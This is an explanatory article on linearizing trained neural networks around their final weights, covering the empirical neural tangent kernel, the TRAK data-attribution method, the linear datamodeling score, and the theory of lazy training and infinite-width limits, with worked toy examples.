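# When a trained neural network behaves like its linear approximation around the final weights

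## What does it mean to linearize a trained network?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for the label "penguin". The output depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, sometimes billions of them. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on a collection of examples. Because the output depends on the weights in a complicated way, it is hard to tell, for example, whether the network would still have recognised a certain penguin if one particular photograph had been missing from its training data. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, statisticians have been able to approximate the answer well with little computation since the early 1980s. For a neural network, the direct way to find out is to retrain it without the photograph.

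Linearizing a trained network means replacing it with a model that is linear in the weights and matches the network exactly at one chosen setting of them. The aim is to use methods that statisticians developed for linear models. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) linearizes the network at its final weights and uses the resulting model to trace predictions back to training examples. The method works only to the extent that the linear model approximates the network well, and Park and colleagues list this dependence among its limitations.

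### The expansion

Write f(x; θ) for the output on an input x of a network with weights θ. Let the output be a single number; a classifier with ten classes has ten such outputs, and the same treatment applies to each. Now pick some setting of the weights and call it c. The first-order Taylor expansion of the network around c is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; c) + ∇f(x; c) · (θ − c).

The gradient ∇f(x; c) lists, for each weight, the rate at which the output on x changes as that weight moves away from c while the others stay fixed. The dot is an inner product, which multiplies each entry by the change in its weight from c and adds up the results. The setting c is called the *expansion point*. When c is the setting at the end of training, the right-hand side is called the *linearized surrogate*.

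A toy case with two weights makes this concrete. Let the network compute a·e^(bx), and expand around a = 1, b = 1. The gradient is the pair (e^x, x·e^x), so the approximation is

e^x + (a − 1)·e^x + (b − 1)·x·e^x.

Doubling the change in a doubles its contribution, which is what linearity in the weights means. But the same expression is still a curve when plotted against x. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) stress in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that a linearized neural network is generally not a linear function of its input. It is linear in the gradient, which usually depends non-linearly on the input. A linearized image classifier can therefore separate classes that a linear classifier on the pixel values could not.

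At x = 1, moving b from 1 to 1.1 raises the toy network's output from 2.718 to 3.004, while the expansion gives 2.990. Moving b from 1 to 2 raises the output to 7.389, while the expansion gives 5.437. This move is ten times longer, but its error is well over a hundred times larger. Smooth functions generally follow this pattern, and Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, write the error as a term of the order of the squared length of the move. Every smooth network is therefore close to its linearization if the weights move little enough. How little is enough depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the way, which the expansion does not measure.

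The gradient in the same formula can also serve as a row of data describing x, with one column per weight. The expansion is then an ordinary linear model fitted to that data, apart from the known starting term f(x; c). Baratin and colleagues call these columns *tangent features*. For a photograph, each feature is how the score would respond to a small change in one weight. Two photographs have similar features when the same small changes would raise the score on both.

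### The tangent kernel

The inner product of two inputs' tangent features is a natural measure of how similar the inputs are for a given network:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; c) · ∇f(x′; c).

This is the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, or eNTK. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the neural tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to describe how a network's output changes during training, and proved their main results for networks whose layers grow infinitely wide. "Empirical" means that the kernel is computed on an actual, finite network. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the word "tangent" comes from the Taylor expansion.

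A kernel entry also has a direct meaning in terms of training, which Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, derive in two lines. Suppose the network takes one small gradient step on the training example x′. The weights move by −η·χ·∇f(x′; c), where η is the step size and χ is the rate at which the loss (the measure of error) changes with the output. Put that move into the expansion, and the output on some other input x changes by

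−η·χ·K(x, x′).

The kernel entry measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. If the entry is zero, then to first order the step does not change the output on x.

A *kernel machine* is a predictor built out of such similarities. It keeps the training examples x₁, …, xₙ, gives each a coefficient αᵢ, and handles a new input by computing its similarity to each stored example, multiplying by the coefficients and adding up. A linearized network trained by gradient descent has this form. Each step moves the weights along the gradients of training examples, so the total displacement θ − c is a weighted sum of those gradients, and the prediction becomes

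f(x; c) + α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ).

Chizat and colleagues describe this as a kernel method with an offset. With squared-error loss, the kernel part fits the difference between the true value y and the network's output at c, f(x; c).

The sum has one term per training example. The coefficients are fit jointly, so removing one example also changes the coefficients of the others, and a term can't simply be read as its example's share of the prediction. The linear form does provide a tractable way to estimate the effect of removing an example.

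### Where to expand

The kernel is well defined at any setting of the weights, as Malladi and colleagues note, and researchers have linearized networks around three different settings. Much of the theory, including that of Jacot and colleagues, concerns the random initial weights. Malladi and colleagues linearize around pretrained weights, the weights a language model has after general training on text but before fine-tuning, which trains it further for a particular task. TRAK linearizes around the final weights.

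These approximations differ even for the same network. In the toy case, suppose training starts at a = 1, b = 0 and ends at a = 1, b = 1. At the start, the tangent features are (1, x), and the kernel entry for the inputs 1 and 2 is 3. At the end, the features are (e^x, x·e^x), and the same entry is about 60. A theorem about the kernel at the start would be of little help to someone working with the kernel at the end.

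An expansion around the initial weights can describe the trained network only if it stays accurate over the entire course of training. An expansion around the final weights has to stay accurate from those weights to the ones the network would have had with somewhat different training data. That distance may be shorter, but the definition doesn't guarantee it, since a retrained network starts again from scratch and may end up somewhere else. Chizat and colleagues observe that whether training stays close to its linearization depends on local properties of the network around its starting weights, and that these properties can vary a lot from one region of weight space to another. Good results at the final weights therefore do not by themselves show that the network trained like a linear model, and a network that departed from its initial linearization early on may still be close to linear around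 its final weights.

At the final weights, the surrogate's output exactly matches the trained network's because the second term of the expansion is zero there. That match is not evidence that the surrogate is accurate at other weights, so any test of the surrogate has to move the weights or refit the model.

### Whether the features move

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, describe the functions a network could compute, one for each setting of its weights, as a curved surface. Training traces a path along this surface. Linearizing the network at a point on the path means replacing the surface with the flat plane that touches it there. The more the plane's orientation changes during training, the more it matters which point a researcher picks.

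Training in which the planes stay nearly parallel is called *lazy training*, a term that *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) calls "somewhat irreverent". Chizat and colleagues define it by comparing two training runs from the same initial weights, one on the network and one on its linearization. The two runs always stay close at the beginning, and training is lazy if they are still close when it stops.

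Malladi and colleagues break the idea into two conditions. The first is that each training step changes the output by about as much as a first-order expansion at the current weights would give. The second is that the tangent features stay close to what they were before training. A small enough step size guarantees the first condition for any smooth network, but not the second, because thousands of tiny steps can move the weights far enough to change the features completely. A network can therefore meet the first condition at every step and still behave nothing like a linear model over training as a whole.

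Substantial change in the tangent features is called *feature learning*. Baratin and colleagues trained a six-layer network to tell whether a point in a square lies inside a central disk, and looked at the leading eigenfunctions of the tangent kernel, which are roughly the patterns the network can learn fastest. After a number of training steps, the kernel had come to reflect the task, with circular patterns matching the edge of the disk among its leading eigenfunctions.

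For a lazy network, linearizing at the initial weights and at the final weights gives nearly the same surrogate, so theory about the first carries over to the second. For a network that learns features, the linearization at the initial weights does not describe the trained network, but the one at the final weights still might. However, the final kernel depends on the training data, including any example whose removal one might want to study, and the surrogate keeps that kernel fixed when the example is removed.

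*Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) gave the kernel at the final weights its usual name, the *after kernel*. It has the same formula as the finite-width tangent kernel at initialization, but the gradients are taken after training. Long credits earlier work with studying the kernel before it had this name. Fort and colleagues trained networks normally up to some point, then continued training the linearized model from there, which amounts to learning with the kernel that training had produced so far. Baratin and colleagues tracked how the kernel's spectrum and its alignment with the labels changed during training. The name later appeared in TRAK, which stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel".

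### Predicting the effect of changed data

*Data attribution* is the task of tracing a model's outputs back to its training data. An attribution method takes an input and a training set of n examples, and returns n scores, which measure how important each example is to the output. According to Georgiev, Park and colleagues, good scores should predict how the output would change if the model were trained on a different subset of the data. Their conference slides for *TRAK* give the example of a photograph that a network labels "penguin" with 85% confidence. That confidence might be 96% if the network were trained on one subset, and 34% if it were trained on another.

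The simplest change is to remove a single example. The *leave-one-out influence* of a training example is the output of the network trained on all the data minus the output of the network trained without that example. A positive value means that the example pushes the output up. Measuring this influence for all n examples takes n retrainings. The measurements are also noisy, because training twice on identical data with different random seeds can produce networks that behave quite differently, and the effect of one example may be small by comparison.

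Park and colleagues therefore evaluate attribution methods on larger changes, using the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). They draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, train networks on each subset, and record the output on the input of interest. They also predict that output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the recorded outputs and the predictions, which is the correlation between their positions when each list is sorted. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

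Suppose there are three training examples, A, B and C, with scores of 3, 1 and −2, and that the subsets are the three possible pairs. The outputs here are invented:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Output after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| B, C | −1 | 3 | 0.9 | 2 |

The scores rank the best subset correctly but swap the other two. The rank differences are 0, 1 and 1, so their squares add up to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues used 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set. They trained five networks on each subset to average out the noise, and took the mean LDS over 2,000 inputs.

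The LDS depends only on the order of the sums and the retrained outputs. If the retrained outputs had been 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3, the LDS would have been a perfect 1, even though the sums 4, 1 and −1 are far from those values. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the LDS either. A high LDS is therefore evidence that a method can rank the outcomes of large changes to the training data. It does not show whether the method correctly predicts how much the outputs change, or whether its score for any single example is close to that example's leave-one-out influence.

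## What does TRAK assume about a network, and what would test it?

TRAK replaces the trained network with its linear approximation around the final weights, treats that approximation as a logistic regression, and estimates leave-one-out influence with a formula for logistic regression.

### From a network to a logistic regression

Park and colleagues begin with a network that chooses between two labels, written 1 and −1. Its output f(x; θ) is a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds that the label is 1. Training looks for the weights that minimize the total loss over the training examples,

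Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ))),

where yᵢ is the label of example i. If f were linear in the weights, this would be logistic regression. Park and colleagues therefore replace f with its expansion around the final weights, θ*. Gathering the terms that do not depend on θ gives

f(xᵢ; θ) ≈ gᵢ · θ + bᵢ,

where gᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ; θ*) is the example's vector of tangent features and bᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ*) − gᵢ · θ* is a fixed offset. For the toy network a·e^(bx) with final weights a = 1 and b = 1, the input x = 1 has tangent features (2.718, 2.718) and an offset of −2.718.

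The loss then becomes

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(gᵢ · θ + bᵢ))),

which is a logistic regression with one coefficient for every weight in the network. The only unusual part is that each example has its own offset. The offsets do not depend on θ, so the standard results for logistic regression still apply.

For a classifier with more than two labels, let p be the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and take the output to be the log-odds of that label, f = log(p/(1 − p)). The usual training loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + exp(−f)), which is the two-label loss with every yᵢ equal to 1. For example, if p is 0.85, then f is 1.735 and both expressions for the loss come to 0.163.

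TRAK linearizes only the log-odds and keeps the curved relationship between the log-odds and the loss. Park and colleagues report that linearizing the loss itself does not work well, because the loss is a highly non-linear function of the log-odds. For example, when the correct class has probability p = 0.95, the loss is 0.051 and falls at a rate of 0.05 per unit of log-odds. If the log-odds rise by 2, a straight line predicts an impossible negative loss of −0.049, while the true loss is 0.007.

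### The Newton step

Refitting the surrogate without each training example in turn would still take n fits. TRAK instead adapts an approximation that Daryl Pregibon published for logistic regression in 1981. Newton's method minimizes a function by fitting a quadratic with the same slope and curvature at the current point and moving to the quadratic's minimum. At the fitted coefficients, the gradients of the training examples' losses sum to zero. Without example i they no longer do, and a single Newton step estimates the new minimum.

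Write pᵢ for the probability of example i's correct label, and H = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)gⱼgⱼᵀ for the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. When every label is 1, the estimated leave-one-out influence of example i on the output for x is

(1 − pᵢ) · g(x)ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / [1 − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ].

For an example labelled −1, the formula also has a minus sign. The factor 1 − pᵢ measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights, and it is close to zero if the model is already confident of the right answer. The term g(x)ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ is a modified tangent kernel, in which a direction counts for less if the training data already constrain it. The denominator corrects for the curvature lost when the example is removed.

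Park and colleagues found that the denominator and the factors pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) in H had little effect on their estimates, so they dropped them. If G is the matrix with the gradients gᵢ as its rows, the simplified score is

(1 − pᵢ) · g(x)ᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹gᵢ.

The full method also shortens the gradients by random projection, averages over several trained networks and shrinks small scores to zero.

A coin that landed heads six times and tails twice illustrates the effect of the simplification. We can estimate its log-odds of heads using logistic regression with one coefficient, giving each head the feature 1, each tail the feature −1, and every flip the label 1. The fitted coefficient is log 3, or 1.099. Deleting a head lowers it to log 2.5, and deleting a tail raises it to log 6.

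| Example deleted | True influence | Newton step | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head | 0.182 | 0.190 | 0.031 |
| A tail | −0.693 | −0.571 | −0.094 |

This model is already linear, so none of the error comes from linearization. The Newton step is roughly right. The simplified scores are about six times smaller than the Newton estimates, but the factor is the same for both deletions, so the two methods would rank them in the same order. A shared factor doesn't change the LDS, which depends only on ranks, but it means that a TRAK score doesn't estimate how many units the output would move. The factor can differ between examples when the model is more certain about some than others.

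### Why the original data cannot test the surrogate

A *stationary point* of the training loss is a setting of the weights where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. By the chain rule, the slope at θ* is

Σ ℓ′ᵢ gᵢ,

where ℓ′ᵢ is the rate at which example i's loss changes with its output. Now consider the surrogate at the same point. Its outputs there match the network's exactly, so each ℓ′ᵢ is the same, and its gradients are the gᵢ by construction. The two losses therefore have exactly the same slope at θ*. If θ* is a stationary point of the network's loss, it is also a stationary point of the surrogate's loss. And because the surrogate's loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, every stationary point of it is a global minimum.

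So a researcher who fits the surrogate to the original training data can recover the network's own weights, and therefore all of its outputs, without learning whether the approximation is good. The argument doesn't use the network's behaviour away from θ*. It would hold even if the network were highly non-linear a tiny distance away, or if θ* were a saddle point of the network's loss, where the loss still falls in some directions.

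Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) state in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that, under their assumptions, the surrogate's solution equals the original weights. They explain this intuitively by saying that the expansion is accurate near those weights. But the matching slopes, convexity and their assumption that the surrogate's loss has only one minimizer are enough to give the result without that accuracy.

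That last assumption matters when a network has more weights than training examples, because some directions in weight space are then at right angles to every gᵢ. Moving the weights along such a direction leaves the surrogate's training outputs unchanged but may change its output on a test input. The surrogate's problem then has no unique solution unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, picks one out.

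### What has to hold

The argument so far assumes that θ* is a stationary point, which can't be exactly true for large networks trained with the plain logistic loss. With every label equal to 1, stationarity requires the sum of the vectors (1 − pᵢ)gᵢ to be zero. Each 1 − pᵢ is positive at any finite weights, so if there are more weights than examples and the gradients are linearly independent, the sum can't be zero and some small change to the weights will always lower the loss. This is awkward because Park and colleagues expect linearization to be most accurate for networks with many more weights than examples.

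Training usually includes *weight decay*, which penalizes large weights, and Park and colleagues used it for their image classifiers. The final weights can then be a stationary point of the loss plus the penalty. The slope argument still holds if the surrogate's problem includes the same penalty. The penalty also gives that problem a unique solution. TRAK's formula has no penalty term. Tong and colleagues sketch a version with the penalty for networks with more weights than examples, but they prove their main results only for networks with fewer weights than examples.

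A modest failure of stationarity does not seem to ruin TRAK's scores. Park and colleagues stopped training early on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and computed the scores from the unfinished networks. The LDS was 0.100 after one pass through the data, 0.265 after ten, 0.293 after fifteen and 0.308 after twenty-five, so TRAK could rank outcomes nearly as well long before training ended. But stopping early also changes the tangent features and the probabilities, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the loss in LDS comes from the missing stationarity.

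The other assumptions concern what happens when the training data change. One is that retraining leaves the tangent features unchanged. The surrogate uses the same gᵢ for the remaining examples, and the same g(x) for the test input, no matter which examples are removed. To justify random projection, Park and colleagues make a stronger assumption. They treat the gradients as fixed at their final values throughout training, which amounts to assuming lazy training. Predicting the effect of a deletion requires only that the gradients at the retrained weights resemble those at θ*.

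The retrained weights must also be near enough to θ* for the expansion to hold. For a smooth network, the two assumptions are closely related, since a small enough change in the weights cannot change the gradients much. If the gradients stay constant along the straight line from θ* to the retrained weights, the expansion is exact at any distance.

However, distance between weights is a poor guide here. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with all their connections, leaves its function unchanged but can move the weights a long way. A network retrained from a new random start may therefore be far from θ* and still compute a similar function. The surrogate requires that some set of weights computing the retrained network's function lie close to θ*, which is harder to check than the distance between the retrained weights and θ*.

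### An example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and its output is θ on every training input and θ² on a test input. It is trained with squared error on three examples, whose targets are 1, 2 and 3. Training sets θ to the mean of the targets, 2, so the test output is 4. The gradient of θ² at θ = 2 is also 4, so the linear surrogate's test output is 4 + 4(θ − 2).

Each row of the table shows what happens when someone removes examples and retrains.

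| Targets removed | New θ | True test output | Surrogate's test output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The error equals the square of the shift in θ. Removing the second example doubles the shift and quadruples the error. The error grows from one seventh to one third of the true change in the output.

The surrogate computes the right θ in every row because the training outputs are linear in θ and the loss is quadratic, so a Newton step reaches the new minimum exactly. The whole error comes from the test input, whose tangent feature is 2θ. Retraining changes this feature from 4 to 3 and then to 2, while the surrogate keeps it at 4.

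Swapping the roles produces the other kind of error. If the training outputs are θ² and the test output is θ, with training targets 1, 4 and 7, then θ = 2 is again a solution. Without the target 7, the best value of θ² is 2.5, and θ falls to 1.581. The surrogate's training outputs are 4θ − 4, which equal 2.5 at θ = 1.625. The surrogate gives the exact test output for any given θ, but the wrong θ after retraining. The error is small if retraining ends at θ = 1.581. But θ = −1.581 fits the remaining data just as well, and a run that started from a negative weight would end there. The surrogate's test output would then be off by more than 3.

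Both kinds of error can occur at once in a real network, since every input's tangent features may change.

### Four ways to test the surrogate

*Local accuracy* is how closely the surrogate follows the network's output when the weights move. To measure it, a researcher picks a displacement δ and compares the true output at θ* + δ with f(x; θ*) + g(x) · δ. Every smooth network passes this test if δ is small enough. A random direction is also a weak test, since retraining does not move the weights at random, so the most relevant displacement is one that retraining produces.

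Malladi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on language models. They linearized each model around its pretrained weights and used the full change in weights from fine-tuning as the displacement. The linearized model passed if it gained at least half as much task accuracy over the pretrained model as the fine-tuned network did, a threshold they say they chose by hand. A linearized model could pass and still give quite different outputs from the fine-tuned network on many inputs.

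*Refit accuracy* is the test accuracy of a new linear model trained on the network's tangent features, which are the gradients for each training example at one setting of the weights. Researchers compare it with the network's own test accuracy. To fit the linear model, Long used a hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) used kernel ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

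Neither local accuracy nor refit accuracy implies the other. An untrained network is nearly linear for small enough changes to its random starting weights, but its features there may be nearly useless for the task. A refit can be accurate without local accuracy because it uses the network only at the weights where the researcher took the gradients. Malladi and colleagues make a related point about fine-tuning. If a kernel model matches the fine-tuned network's performance, the gradients are good enough features to solve the task, but fine-tuning may have solved it in a different way.

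Refits also need care because TRAK's surrogate includes the offsets bᵢ, which carry over the trained network's own outputs, while a linear model trained only on the gradients has no offsets. A refit without offsets tests the features, and it can fail even where the surrogate matches the network perfectly. In the θ² example, the tangent feature is 1 for the training inputs and 4 for the test input. The refit learns a coefficient of 2, so it outputs 8 on the test input, where the network outputs 4. The surrogate adds a test offset of −4, which brings its output to 4.

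*Output fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on each example. Possible measures include the correlation between the two sets of outputs, the average gap between them, and the share of inputs on which the two models choose the same label. Two models can be equally accurate and still have low fidelity. For example, two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different inputs. Attribution is usually meant to explain why the network gave one particular output, so a surrogate that matches only the network's average accuracy would be of little use.

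By the slope argument, the full surrogate automatically matches the network on the original data at a stationary point. Checking for this match is informative only for a model that doesn't include the network's outputs through the offsets, such as a refit on the gradients alone.

*Counterfactual accuracy* is how well the surrogate predicts the outputs of networks retrained on altered data. Data attribution ultimately depends on this test, which takes the most compute because it requires retraining. For a single deletion, the measure is the gap between the predicted and true leave-one-out influence. For large random deletions, the usual measure is the LDS.

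The θ² example shows that a model can pass every test on the original data but fail this one. Retrained on all three examples, the surrogate recovers θ = 2 and matches every output exactly, but is wrong by 0.25 after one deletion and by 1 after two. The LDS would miss the errors from single deletions because the surrogate ranks the test outputs for the three possible pairs of examples correctly. The true outputs are 2.25, 4 and 6.25, and the surrogate's are 2, 4 and 6.

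*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a similar gap in real networks. If you take the after kernel of a network trained on n examples and refit it on the same examples, it comes very close to the network's accuracy. But the after kernel keeps improving as the network trains on more data, so no single after kernel can reproduce how the network's accuracy grows with the size of its training set. The kernel matches the network's accuracy at one size because training on that much data has already shaped it. This is a problem for predicting the effect of removing half of the data, but less clearly for predicting the effect of removing one example out of fifty thousand, which may barely change the kernel.

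### The evidence that TRAK cites

Park and colleagues cite four earlier works to support the linearization step. They say these works suggest that the approximation "can be relatively accurate", especially for networks with many more weights than examples. The four works differ in the weights around which they linearize the network and in what they test.

| Work | Expansion point | What it tests |
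|---|---|---|
| Jacot and colleagues | Random initial weights | Local accuracy throughout training, by a proof for infinitely wide networks |
| Wei and colleagues | Random initial weights, or weights pretrained on other images | Refit accuracy |
| Long | Final weights | Refit accuracy |
| Malladi and colleagues | Pretrained weights | Refit accuracy, local accuracy over fine-tuning, and change in the kernel |

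Only Long's work studies the linear approximation around the final weights, which is the one TRAK uses. It compares error rates on two-class image problems, but does not report whether the refitted model and the network agree on individual images, or whether the after kernel predicts the effect of removing a training image.

The theorem of Jacot and colleagues would also cover TRAK's case, because removing an example does not change a kernel that stays fixed throughout training. But the theorem applies only in the limit of infinite width, and a finite network's kernel can change during training.

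Wei and colleagues worked with realistic image networks, but they compared fine-tuning with the kernel at the weights before fine-tuning, with a randomly reset output layer. TRAK would use the kernel at the weights after fine-tuning. A good result for the earlier kernel makes it plausible that the later one also has useful features, but the comparison did not measure them.

Malladi and colleagues come closest to checking TRAK's assumptions directly, because they tested the expansion and also compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning. Their evidence applies to TRAK's expansion point only where fine-tuning hardly changes the tangent features.

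Park and colleagues also write that TRAK was partly motivated by work showing that regression with the empirical tangent kernel gives "a good approximation to the original model". This overstates what the refit experiments of Long and of Wei and colleagues found. Those experiments compared how often the two models were right, which doesn't establish that one approximates the other.

None of the four works retrained networks on altered data to see whether the surrogate had predicted the result. Park and colleagues did so with the LDS, and they cite their own experiments as a further reason to expect the approximation to work for larger models. This is the right kind of test, but it evaluates TRAK as a whole, so a low score might come from the random projection, and averaging over many networks might hide errors that the linearization makes in each one. Tong and colleagues separate these effects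 by defining a linearized influence that involves neither projection nor the Newton step. They solve the surrogate's problem with and without an example, and compare the change in output with the change in the original model's output when they refit it without that example.

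## When does theory guarantee that the linear approximation is close?

A first-order expansion ignores changes in the gradient as the weights move. For a twice-differentiable network, a standard bound limits the resulting error:

|f(x; c + δ) − f(x; c) − ∇f(x; c) · δ| ≤ ½ · M · ‖δ‖².

Here δ is the move away from the expansion point c, and ‖δ‖ is its Euclidean length. M is the largest curvature of the output on the straight line from c to c + δ, where curvature is measured by the spectral norm of the *Hessian*, the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to the weights. This norm is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change per unit of movement.

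Suppose b moves from 1 to 1.1 in the toy network a·e^(bx), with a and x fixed at 1. The error bound then depends only on the second derivative in b, which is at most 3.004 over that range. The bound is 0.0150, and the true error is 0.0141. If b moves to 2 instead, the bound is 3.69 and the true error is 1.95.

The same M also limits how much the tangent features can change, since the gradients at c and c + δ differ by at most M‖δ‖. A guarantee therefore needs low curvature, a small change in the weights, or enough of both. The error must also be small compared with the change in output that the surrogate is meant to predict, so low curvature doesn't help if the gradient is also tiny.

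### Why curvature falls with width

The *width* of a layer is its number of units. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain why some networks become linear in their weights as they get wider. Their simplest example has a single number x as input and one hidden layer of m units:

f(x; w) = (1/√m) · Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢx).

The function σ is smooth, for example tanh. Each vᵢ is fixed at 1 or −1, and training changes only the weights wᵢ. Each weight affects only its own unit, so the Hessian is diagonal, with entries vᵢσ″(wᵢx)x²/√m. Its spectral norm is the largest of these in absolute value, which shrinks as 1/√m. The squared length of the gradient is the average of x²σ′(wᵢx)² over the units, so it does not shrink as m grows.

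The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in size. With x = 1 and 100 units, the curvature is at most 0.077, so moving the weights a distance of 1 produces an error of at most about 0.038. Making the network four times as wide halves this bound to about 0.019, and making it a hundred times as wide divides the bound by ten.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks whose last layer is linear. With high probability, the curvature everywhere within any fixed radius of the random initial weights is at most of order 1/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Halving this bound requires four times the width, which in a fully connected network means sixteen times as many weights between neighbouring hidden layers.

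These wide networks stay close to linear because their curvature is low. A common explanation is that their weights hardly move, but Liu and colleagues object that this confuses the movement of each weight with the movement of all of them together. In the one-layer example, each weight moves by about 1/√m, but if 10,000 weights each move by 0.01, the total move has length 1. The total couldn't be much shorter, because training has to close the gap between the initial output and the target, and the length of the move is at least that gap divided by the largest gradient along the way.

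They also prove that if the tangent kernel is the same at every setting of the weights, the model must be linear in the weights. The result doesn't hold if the kernel is constant over only part of weight space. For example, a model's output could be x times the distance from its weights to some fixed point. As the weights move around that point, the gradient changes direction but keeps its length, so the kernel entry for x and x′ is always x·x′, even though the output is not linear in the weights. A kernel that stays constant along one training path is therefore good evidence that the model is nearly linear, but it doesn't prove it.

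### Wide networks that stay curved

Even a very wide network can differ from its linear approximation if its output layer is non-linear. When a curved function φ is applied to the output f of a wide, nearly linear network, the Hessian of φ(f) contains the term φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ, whose size depends on the gradient and so doesn't shrink with width. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on a small synthetic problem with three classes, using widths from 30 to a million. Throughout training, they computed the kernel of the network's raw scores and the kernel of its probabilities (the softmax of those scores) at the same weights. As the width grew, the kernel of the scores became nearly constant during training, while the kernel of the probabilities changed substantially at every width.

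A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network has a similar effect. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues put a layer of 3 to 1,000 units between two hidden layers of 10,000 units each. The narrower the middle layer, the more the kernel changed.

The exception for non-linear outputs matters for TRAK when there are more than two labels. With two labels, TRAK linearizes the logit, which is an ordinary linear output. With more, it linearizes the log-odds of the correct label, which is that label's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. This function is non-linear in the scores, so the approximation can have an error even if every score is exactly linear in the weights. For example, if three labels all have score 0, the log-odds of the first are −0.693. Raising the second score by 2 lowers them to −2.127, but the linear approximation gives −1.693. Extra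 width does not remove this error, though it is negligible when the scores change very little, as they may after a single deletion.

### Scaling the output

Chizat and colleagues produce lazy training in another way, which also works for small models. They make the model's initial output zero and multiply its output by a large number α. To reach the same target, the unscaled output has to change only 1/α as much, so the weights move about 1/α as far. Scaling also multiplies the curvature by α, but the linear approximation's error depends on the square of the distance the weights move, so the error falls as α × (1/α)² = 1/α.

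The effect appears in a model with one weight, w, and output α(e^w − 1), trained from w = 0 to output 1.

| α | w after training | Change in the tangent feature | Output of the initial linearization at that w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 100% | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.0953 | 10% | 0.953 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 1% | 0.995 |

Chizat and colleagues prove a general theorem that covers any fixed length of training and does not require a convex loss. For squared error, they also give an explicit bound, which grows with the square of the number of training steps. They assume a strongly convex loss to cover training of unlimited length, meaning that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Squared error is strongly convex, but the logistic loss is not, because it flattens out as the model becomes more confident.

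Liu and colleagues argue that output scaling does not explain why wide networks become linear. Multiplying the output by α has the same effect as dividing the targets by α, and nobody does that in ordinary training. The networks that Jacot and colleagues studied also start with outputs about as large as the targets, not with outputs of zero. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. The criterion that Chizat and colleagues give for lazy training with squared error is that this product should be much smaller than 1:

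(distance from the initial outputs to the targets) × (curvature ÷ squared size of the gradient).

Output scaling makes the product small by reducing the relative size of the targets, while increasing the width does so by reducing the curvature. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier paper's analysis of two-layer networks does not rely on rescaling.

Lazy training worked poorly for the image classifiers that Chizat and colleagues tested in 2019. On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with standard training, but only 61.7% when they scaled its output by ten million to make training lazy. A widened ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Some of the gap reflects slow optimization, since the lazy networks fitted only 61% and 55% of their training images. But the networks that performed well were clearly not lazy, so a theorem about lazy training does not describe them.

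### The infinite-width limit

The best-known results concern networks whose hidden layers grow infinitely wide. Jacot and colleagues proved that, in this limit, the tangent kernel at the random initial weights converges to a fixed kernel that depends on the network's depth, activation function and initial weight variance, but not on the particular random draw. They also proved that the kernel keeps this value throughout any fixed period of training. Liu and colleagues list *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) among the later analyses of this constant kernel.

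The proof assumes a fully connected network with a smooth activation function whose second derivative is bounded. It also assumes that the initial weights are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and that each layer divides its weighted sums by the square root of the number of incoming units. Training must follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the network's outputs, integrated over training time, must stay bounded as the width grows.

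Jacot and colleagues verify the last condition for squared error. The two-label logistic loss also meets it over any fixed training time, because its slope with respect to an output never exceeds 1 in absolute value. But if the network can fit every label and is trained until convergence under the plain logistic loss, its weights keep growing and eventually leave any fixed radius.

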